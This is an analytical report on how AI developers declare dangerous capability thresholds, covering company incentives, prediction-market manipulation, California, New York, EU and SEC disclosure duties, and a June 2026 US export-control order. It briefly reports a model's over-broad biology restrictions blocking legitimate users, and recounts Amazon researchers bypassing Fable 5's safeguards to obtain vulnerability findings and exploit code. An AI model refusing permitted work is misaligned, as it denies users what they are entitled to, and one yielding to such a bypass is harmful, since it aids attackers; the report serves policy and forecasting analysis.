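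Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a stricter default than its 2026 policy. As quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it required staff to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold before the company could keep using its lower safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it was so unsure of this finding that the model would have had trouble passing the 2024 test on the same evidence.

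Before looking at any scores, a forecaster should find out what the developer does when it is unsure whether a model crosses a threshold. Developers currently treat such a model as having crossed CB-1 or High, but seem to treat it as not having crossed CB-2.

### Reasons to hold back a declaration

The rating a company defaults to may depend on the consequences of each rating. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a High rating has little effect on the company once the safeguards for it exist, but a Critical rating could stop its main project, because OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

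Safeguards use computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use for research. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This figure gives an idea of how much computing power serious protections can use, but it does not measure what a biological declaration would require, because OpenAI introduced the monitoring over concerns about cybersecurity and the behaviour of its own agents.

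The restrictions also annoy customers, and a researcher who cannot get an answer from one company's model can try another's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the Mythos 5 system card, described the range of biology questions that sent users to a weaker model as sometimes "comically" broad. Anthropic narrowed the restrictions two months after the launch, which suggests that the loss of legitimate use mattered to the company.

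Competition makes the burdens of a declaration harder to accept. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, one executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The same reasoning applies to declarations that only one company makes. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival.

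Declarations can also have legal consequences. GovAI notes that voluntary safety frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. After an attack, a lawyer could quote a declaration as proof that the company knew its model was dangerous. Governments may also act on what they learn about a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Access later resumed. Other companies have probably noticed how soon the directive followed Anthropic's description of the models, though the timing does not prove that the description prompted it.

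### Reasons to declare

When a developer warns that its model is dangerous, it is also claiming that the model is capable. Anthropic writes on its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* that models of this class are advanced enough in biology and cybersecurity for people to misuse them to create weapons. The passage is meant to explain why the general version has extra safeguards, but a potential customer could easily read it as a recommendation.

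Declaring a risk also protects the company from blame. If someone uses a model in an attack, a developer that had treated the model as dangerous can point to its precautions, which puts it in a far better position than one that had published a finding of "not crossed". This favours precautionary treatment over either firm answer, because the company gets credit for caution without admitting that it released a model it knew to be dangerous.

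A developer's reputation matters to employees, investors and governments as well as customers. Anthropic states in its policy that it hopes to influence the rest of the industry partly by setting an example, which requires announcing what it has done. It could therefore declare early even if doing so brought in no sales.

These incentives should make companies willing to place models over the lower threshold, where the safeguards already exist, but reluctant to place them over the upper one. Anthropic and OpenAI have acted this way in biology. But an honest company whose models fell between the two thresholds would have done the same, so their behavior doesn't show which explanation is right.

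### The charge that declarations are marketing

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Others have made a similar complaint about biology in particular, arguing that some people wanted to restrict freely downloadable models and then settled on biological weapons as the justification.

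Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks within days. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small competitors, but it does not address whether the company benefits from describing its own products as dangerous.

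The developers' actions are their better defence against the charge that their announcements are only publicity. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 blocked a great many customers' questions, which publicity alone would not have required. Anthropic also imposed them while concluding that the model was below CB-2, a less dramatic finding than that it had reached the threshold. The critics still have a point that a developer can make some declarations with little sacrifice. Another High rating from OpenAI brings the company few new obligations and implies that its model is powerful, so its willingness to issue one is not good evidence of its honesty.

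### People who can trade on the answer or change it

A forecasting question can give people at the company a new reason to care about the wording. On a market that uses real money, a Yes share pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so the price works roughly as a probability. Suppose that an employee buys 10,000 Yes shares at $0.30 on whether the company will declare that a model crosses a threshold:

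Profit if Yes = 10,000 × ($1.00 − $0.30) = $7,000

Loss if No = 10,000 × $0.30 = $3,000

If the true chance is 30%, the employee can expect to break even, because 0.30 × $7,000 equals 0.70 × $3,000. An employee who has read a draft of the system card and puts the chance at 95% can expect to make $6,500. This is insider trading, in which someone profits from private knowledge without altering the result.

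Outcome manipulation is different, because the trader changes the event. If the same employee can raise the chance of a declaration from 30% to 60% by arguing for firmer wording, the expected profit rises from nothing to $3,000. The general rule is:

Gain from manipulation = number of shares × change in probability

Manipulation is worthwhile for a trader when this gain outweighs the effort and the risks, such as dismissal or prosecution. Few traders can change an election or the weather, but a declaration is much easier to influence because someone may only need to replace "determined" with "treating as", or publish after the deadline. A trader holding No shares could profit from a delay that looks to colleagues like ordinary caution.

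The size of the market limits the gain. Buying 10,000 shares at a constant $0.30 requires plenty of people willing to sell at that price, and questions about biological thresholds attract few traders. Some markets use an automatic seller that raises the price as people buy. Under a common design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the most that one trader can earn by buying Yes shares from a starting price *p* is:

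Maximum profit = *b* × ln(1/*p*)

The market's organiser chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes prices move more slowly. With *b* at $5,000 and a starting price of $0.30, the limit is about $6,000, however many shares the trader buys. The 10,000 shares would cost about $5,350 instead of $3,000 and push the price to about $0.76, which other traders would notice. An organiser can therefore discourage manipulation by keeping *b* small, but this also gives honest forecasters less reason to take part.

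The sums at stake in a prediction market are trivial for senior staff compared with their shares in the company. Someone with $2 million in company stock gains or loses $20,000 when its value moves by 1%. A declaration's effect on the business is therefore more likely than a bet to influence the executives who approve it. The greater concern in a prediction market is people who see or edit the draft and have less to lose.

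*WIRED* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose what the bets were about. *WIRED* also reported that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts together bet more than $300,000 on the correct outcome. This pattern suggests a leak but does not show who was behind the accounts.

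The platforms have different rules on insider trading. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, bans trading on material non-public information and trading by people who can influence the result. Polymarket adopted similar language in March 2026. Manifold, which uses play money, has allowed people to trade on inside knowledge because it makes the probabilities more accurate.

Manifold's argument for allowing insider trading has some merit, because an employee who has seen the draft and buys Yes shares moves the price toward the truth and informs everyone else. But other forecasters lose to that employee, and they will stop taking part if they expect this to happen often. The argument also fails when someone manipulates the declaration to win a bet, because the price then matches the declaration but the declaration is less accurate. The organiser of a question about a developer's declaration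 should bar the developer's staff and contractors, and whoever will resolve the question, from trading on it.

### Signs that incentives drove a declaration

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can compare the timing and reasoning of a declaration with the evidence behind it. For example, they can check whether the company changed a definition shortly before a decision. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, just before the Mythos 5 decision, and raised the amount of help required to meet the threshold. It presented the rewrite as a clarification, though, and not as a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a public record of changes to company policies.

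Several other decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI deserve the same scrutiny, although each has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The definition changes just before the decision | CB-2, two weeks before the Mythos 5 decision | The company understood the threat better |
| The declaration comes when safeguards are ready, with no jump in test scores | OpenAI's High decision on ChatGPT agent | Capability rose gradually, and the company prepared for it |
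| Similar scores lead to different conclusions | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a virology score in the middle zone, but only Opus 4 received ASL-3 | Other evidence about Opus 4 was more worrying |
| New reasons appear after the results | Two more "disqualifying" weaknesses for Mythos 5.1 | Testers had found new weaknesses |

A single sign is weak evidence, because an honest company would produce most of them occasionally. A forecaster should be more suspicious when several appear together and all favor the answer that burdens the company less. It would help to know whether the company ever changes a definition or discovers a new reason when this makes its position harder.

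A declaration is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to leave the matter uncertain, so the model's capability is the more likely explanation for the firm wording. However, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework during the same weeks, and a company has less reason to avoid issuing a rating when it is revising the consequences of that rating.

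## Declarations that developers make under legal duties

A developer that misdescribes its model under a voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has made some of these misstatements punishable by fines, and New York and the European Union have also passed laws. Anthropic has also begun to make statements about its thresholds to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Legal duties make developers more likely to issue statements and to be honest in them. But none of these laws requires a developer to say publicly, yes or no, whether a named model has crossed a named biological threshold.

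### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These developers must report on "catastrophic risk". For biology, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon and contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models does not count. The harm threshold is far lower than the COVID-scale consequences that CB-2 requires, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California law even if Anthropic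 had correctly judged it to be below CB-2.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and how it tests models against them. The law does not set the thresholds. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. This deadline gives question writers a dependable date for the results. The developer can still choose how to word them, so "we are treating the model as having this capability" would probably satisfy the law as well as a firm finding would.

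Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of report that are exempt from public records requests. Every three months, or on another schedule that it chooses, a developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If someone used a model in an attack that met the law's definition, the developer would have to tell the office within 15 days of discovering this.

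A developer may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Biological test results are an obvious candidate for redaction, and developers are probably most likely to withhold the most worrying ones.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that makes a banned statement, leaves out a required document or breaks its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The amount is small for these companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion,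 so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 0.001% of it. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim would probably worry the company more than the fine.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that made it closely resemble SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

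The main difference for forecasters may come from New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to write rules as broad. The department might use that authority to make developers report in a standard form, which would make questions much easier to resolve. Until it does, anyone forecasting a question that relies on New York filings also has to predict what the rules will require.

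The EU's AI Act applies its requirements for models with "systemic risk" to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's cut-off (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it.

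The code requires signatories to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define tiers of risk and send a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. Forecasters would find this estimate very useful, but they may never see it, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

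The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, or gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

Maximum fine = 0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

Europe's penalties therefore deter inaccuracy much more strongly than California's, but they apply to documents that mostly go to officials, whereas California's apply to documents that anyone can read.

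### Models that the law misses

SB 53 may not cover many of the models that forecasters ask about. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, as SB 53 requires. These models are therefore not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic did not have to publish a report on them. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

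Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so forecasters have not yet lost any information. But developers usually keep their training figures secret, so if a report fails to appear, a resolver can't tell whether the developer broke the law or had no duty to publish. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that future rules start at 10²⁵ operations. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

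A model that stays inside the company is even harder to track. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, even if only to a few vetted partners. If Anthropic used a model only internally, it would not have to publish a report, and it would send any risk assessment of that use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

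In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only for risks from automated research or from AI systems acting against people's intentions. An internal model's biological capabilities could therefore cross CB-2 without California law or Anthropic's policy requiring the company to tell the public.

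### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic sets out its legal commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document that remains voluntary and has different definitions. In the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for harms such as existential threats, and leaves legal definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

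Anthropic's policy and its compliance framework also cover different dangers. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for radiological or nuclear weapons, which SB 53 includes. It also has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic assesses under the compliance framework's system of tiers. FutureSearch reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed in the lower cyber tier because it could not carry out new kinds of attack by itself. A question about "any next-tier threshold" at Anthropic can therefore refer to both documents, and its writer should name them.

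California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own legal framework, or for misleading people about whether it does. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it does not violate the duty to follow its legal framework.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader because it applies to statements in any document. Suppose Anthropic wrote in a system card that a frontier model did not cross CB-2, knowing that it did. Although CB-2 is a voluntary threshold, the statement would mislead readers about a danger that the law covers, so the attorney general would have good grounds to sue. Voluntary determinations about the most powerful models therefore already have some legal backing.

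### The November 2026 share-offering filing

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the document misstates an important fact or is misleading because of an omission, so lawyers check the wording closely.

Anthropic filed its first version on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. In the second, on 10 November, it wrote, according to Zinner, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this determination on its overall progress and on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated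 any current model as exceeding the threshold.

This statement is firmer than anything Anthropic has written about a biological threshold being crossed, because the company used the word "determination" and did not call the step precautionary. But it named no model, and it didn't specify which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

The name may be missing more because of how the threshold is defined than because of any wish to be evasive. Anthropic's policy allows the threshold to be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. Progress over several generations of models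 can meet the second condition even if no single model does. The filing is therefore consistent with the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which Anthropic placed that model below the threshold.

The filing would have settled some forecasting questions and not others:

| Sample question | Answer after 10 November |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic stated that it has met its threshold for automated AI research? | Yes |
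| Has Anthropic stated that a named model meets the threshold? | No |
| Has Anthropic stated that it has observed the required rate of progress? | No |
| Has Anthropic announced on its policy page that it has met the threshold? | No |

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A resolver who checked only the places where Anthropic normally discusses its thresholds would have missed the determination.

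Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. If a determination covers the whole company and names no model, it is also unclear whether this rule applies to any model, although Anthropic separately plans to have its risk reports reviewed once it meets the threshold.

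Outsiders can't check the determination either. In August, Anthropic reported that progress was speeding up by a factor of less than 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, already very close to 2. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November determination relies on.

CB-2 is less likely to produce this problem because Anthropic defines it by what AI systems can do for a weapons team, not by the company's rate of progress, so a statement that a model crosses CB-2 would more naturally name the model. Anthropic could still write "our models", or first announce the crossing in a filing that few biosecurity researchers read.

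### Honest statements and vague ones

The November filing is good evidence that liability can lead developers to disclose information. Anthropic told investors about the determination without announcing it elsewhere, probably because leaving it out would have been risky. The deletion of the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model is further evidence of this. That sentence may still have been literally true, but an investor who read it could easily have concluded that the threshold was some way off.

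Liability also encourages companies to make statements that nobody can prove wrong. Anthropic's filing has 90 pages on risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A company that fears a lawsuit over an omission will list nearly every risk, so a warning that someone could misuse its models to make a biological weapon gives a forecaster almost no information. Mowshowitz regards such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic used this one to play down the dangers. FutureSearch expects that Anthropic may become more cautious about formal declarations as a newly public company.

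"We are treating the model as if it crosses CB-2" is a much safer statement for a company than "The model does not cross CB-2", which can turn out to be false even if the company does everything it said it would. Legal duties therefore probably give companies another reason to prefer precautionary treatment to a firm finding. They should also make a firm "does not cross" statement more credible, though it could still be an honest mistake, which SB 53's good-faith exception allows for.

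The deterrent works best against lies about things the company plainly knows, such as whether it has made a determination, but does little to improve the judgment behind the determination. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. Without those checks, a legally required report is more dependable than a system card but otherwise much the same.

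### The five tests and sample criteria

The filings differ most in whether the public can see them and whether they identify a model:

| Filing | Public | Dated | Specific | Stable in meaning | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report on a new model | Yes, with redactions | Yes, by the day of deployment | Covers one model, but the developer chooses the wording | The developer can change thresholds, but must explain material changes | No |
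| SB 53 summary of internal risks | No | Every three months or on another schedule | Forecasters can't tell | Forecasters can't tell | No |
| RAISE Act disclosures | Depends partly on the rules | From 2027 | Depends partly on the rules | Rules may change | No |
| EU report on a model | A summary at most | Usually by market release | Covers one model and its risk tiers | The developer can change its tiers | No |
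| Share-offering filing | Yes | Yes, by filing date | May concern the whole company | Wording can change within days, but old versions stay public | No |

The SB 53 report is the best of these for a question about biology. It is better than a voluntary system card mainly because the developer can't skip it or publish it late. A question should accept either document, since the resolver may not know whether the model was large enough for the law to apply:

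> What will Anthropic conclude about CB-2 in the first system card or SB 53 report that it publishes for a new model in 2027? The possible answers are "crossed, treated as crossed or not ruled out", "not crossed", "no conclusion", "conclusion redacted" and "no document published". CB-2 is defined in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The document counts whether or not SB 53 required it.

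Redaction has its own answer because annulling the question when text is redacted would exclude the cases with the most worrying results. The last answer covers a long pause in releases.

A filing with the SEC suits a question about the company's overall position:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will Anthropic state in a document filed with the SEC that it has determined that it or any of its models has met its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons? The statement may concern a named model, future models or the company as a whole. A statement that Anthropic may meet the threshold, or that someone could misuse its models, does not count. Withdrawing the statement later does not change the answer.

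A question with the same wording about automated AI research would have resolved No on the filing of 2 November and Yes on the filing of 10 November. A question meant to cover only models already in use should omit "future models or the company as a whole", though Anthropic might then declare the threshold met without the question resolving Yes.

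## Using government findings and actions

A government finding is a published conclusion or formal act by a public body that bears on an AI model's biological risk. Such findings can avoid the conflict of interest in a developer's declaration, because governments do not sell the models they judge. Governments have published a good deal about AI and about biological weapons, but very little about how much a named model could help someone build such a weapon. In June 2026 the US government forced two named models off the market, but its stated reason was unrelated to biology.

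Government sources fall into four kinds:

| Source | Who decides | What the public sees | Delay | Interests of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results from government AI institutes | Institute staff, though senior officials can stop publication | Summaries, without details of dangerous tasks | Days to more than a year | Keeping developers' cooperation; supporting national industry |
| Intelligence and treaty-compliance assessments | Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries | Short unclassified versions | Usually a year between editions | Protecting secret sources; supporting foreign policy |
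| Expert reports that governments commission | Independent authors | The whole report | Months behind the evidence | Finding wording that many experts can accept |
| Binding acts | Ministers and agency heads | Sometimes only that the act exists | Days, but the reasons may never appear | Appearing to be in control; settling political disputes |

### Test results from government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the most detailed government results on biology. The institute, which is part of the British government, had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in two years. People with PhDs averaged 38% on its open-ended biology questions. The best models of 2025 scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms.

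The institute also studied uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored the protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing. The institute also checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

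This figure is easy to misread, because odds are not the same as the success rates in the uplift ratio *U*. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that 10% of the internet group had succeeded:

Odds with AI = 4.7 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.52

Success rate with AI = 0.52 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 34%

U = 34% ÷ 10% = 3.4

If half the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio of 4.7 would give a success rate of 82% with AI and a *U* of only about 1.6. In its planning trial, Anthropic treated a *U* of 5 as a sign of significant added risk. A resolver can't compare the 4.7 directly with that 5, because an odds ratio and *U* are different quantities.

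A question about whether the British government would report that AI helps novices with dangerous biology could reasonably have resolved Yes on this result. The same result could not have resolved a question about a named model, because the institute set out to describe trends rather than compare particular models or developers. That choice probably also helps it stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and acknowledges that it may underestimate models' full capabilities. Its results can also be slow to appear. It first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024, about a year before it published this account.

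The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It does name models, but the ones in its published evaluations are mostly Chinese. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These reports contain little biology. CAISI's November 2025 tests of Kimi K2 Thinking covered cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation included biology only as part of a general science test that OpenAI had developed, according to CAISI's list of benchmarks.

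CAISI presents its results in terms of national rivalry. In 2025, it announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The tests may be sound, but an agency with an interest in showing that American models are better has less reason to announce that an American model is dangerous.

CAISI may not be free to publish its findings. On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

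The pause was only partial. In July the centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within days of the model's release. The centre can therefore still publish quickly on a Chinese model's cyber capabilities, but a forecaster should not assume it would do the same for an American model's biological capabilities.

A question that counts "findings by the US government" should specify whether scientific papers about research at government laboratories qualify. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot trial with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. They had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a harmless peptide, using either an AI reasoning model or the internet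 alone. The US Department of Energy owns the laboratory, but the paper is not a statement by the department.

### Intelligence assessments and expert reports

Intelligence agencies mostly assess what states and groups intend and are able to do. In its August 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cited the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which warned that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". The assessment also said that several countries probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

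The advances in the intelligence agencies' warning include synthetic biology and genome editing. Anthropic added that access to frontier AI models could accelerate the state programmes. A quick reader could easily attribute Anthropic's conclusion to the agencies, so a resolver should always check the original document.

The US State Department's yearly report on arms-control treaties covers the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans these weapons. In the April 2024 edition, the department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Such assessments are about whether a country is complying with the treaty, so they could stay the same from one year to the next even if one of these programmes began using a language model and doubled its pace.

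Both documents are public and appear regularly, but officials remove anything that could expose a secret source, which would include any evidence of which AI model a foreign laboratory uses. The assessments also have diplomatic consequences, so a government has reasons to accuse a rival more readily than a partner.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a fully public expert report, written by independent researchers with the backing of more than 30 countries. However, it is not the official view of any of those governments. Much of its information on biological weapons also comes from developers, including its account of their precautionary safeguards. A question that accepted this report as a government finding would therefore resolve partly on developers' own declarations, repeated in the report.

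### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

Binding acts have the clearest effects, but the reasons for them can be hard to establish. The US administration set up its new system for reviewing AI models under an executive order of 2 June, which created a voluntary arrangement and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Four months after the June order, Conner, who works on technology policy at a liberal think tank, still could not determine which models the system covered.

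A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

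The department did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and has often done so to restrict chip sales to China. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once and stay secret, though public rules sometimes follow. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic's description and on journalists who had seen a copy.

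Those journalists summarised the reason differently. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", but cited laws about civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

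These accounts are consistent because the letter gave a legal ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, but apparently no facts to show why these models posed that risk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers behind the order. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to military intelligence.

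A cybersecurity issue prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, described this as enabling a "cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

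Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order and the factual basis of the claimed risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested all the models against one standard. They requested an answer by 26 June.

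On that day, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. The new letter stated that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models in a public post that referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

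### Why the order says little about biology

No published account of the letter mentions biological weapons. The best case for counting the order as a biological finding is that it covered both models entirely, not only their cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic later wrote that Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. An official worried about foreign military intelligence might well have had that risk in mind.

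The way the dispute ended makes it unlikely that the order was about biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained by the company, that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier dealt only with cybersecurity, so it would not have resolved a concern about biology, yet officials lifted the controls soon afterwards. Commerce can also require licences for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that power would have been a more natural basis for an order about biological weapons. Another Lawfare article treats biological threats as a possible future crisis of the same kind, in which a model's new abilities surprise policymakers.

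The table shows how the order and its withdrawal would have resolved five questions:

| Sample question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US government legally restrict access to a named AI model by 30 June 2026? | Yes | The letter imposed a licence requirement |
| Will the US government ban the public from using a named AI model by 30 June 2026? | Disputed | The order covered foreign nationals; Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone |
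| Will the US government find that a named AI model threatens national security by 30 June 2026? | Disputed | The letter relied on a risk of diversion, but the department did not publish it |
| Will the US government find that a named AI model could help someone make a biological weapon by 30 June 2026? | No | No official gave this reason |
| Will US export controls restrict a named Claude model on 31 July 2026? | No | Lutnick had withdrawn the controls |

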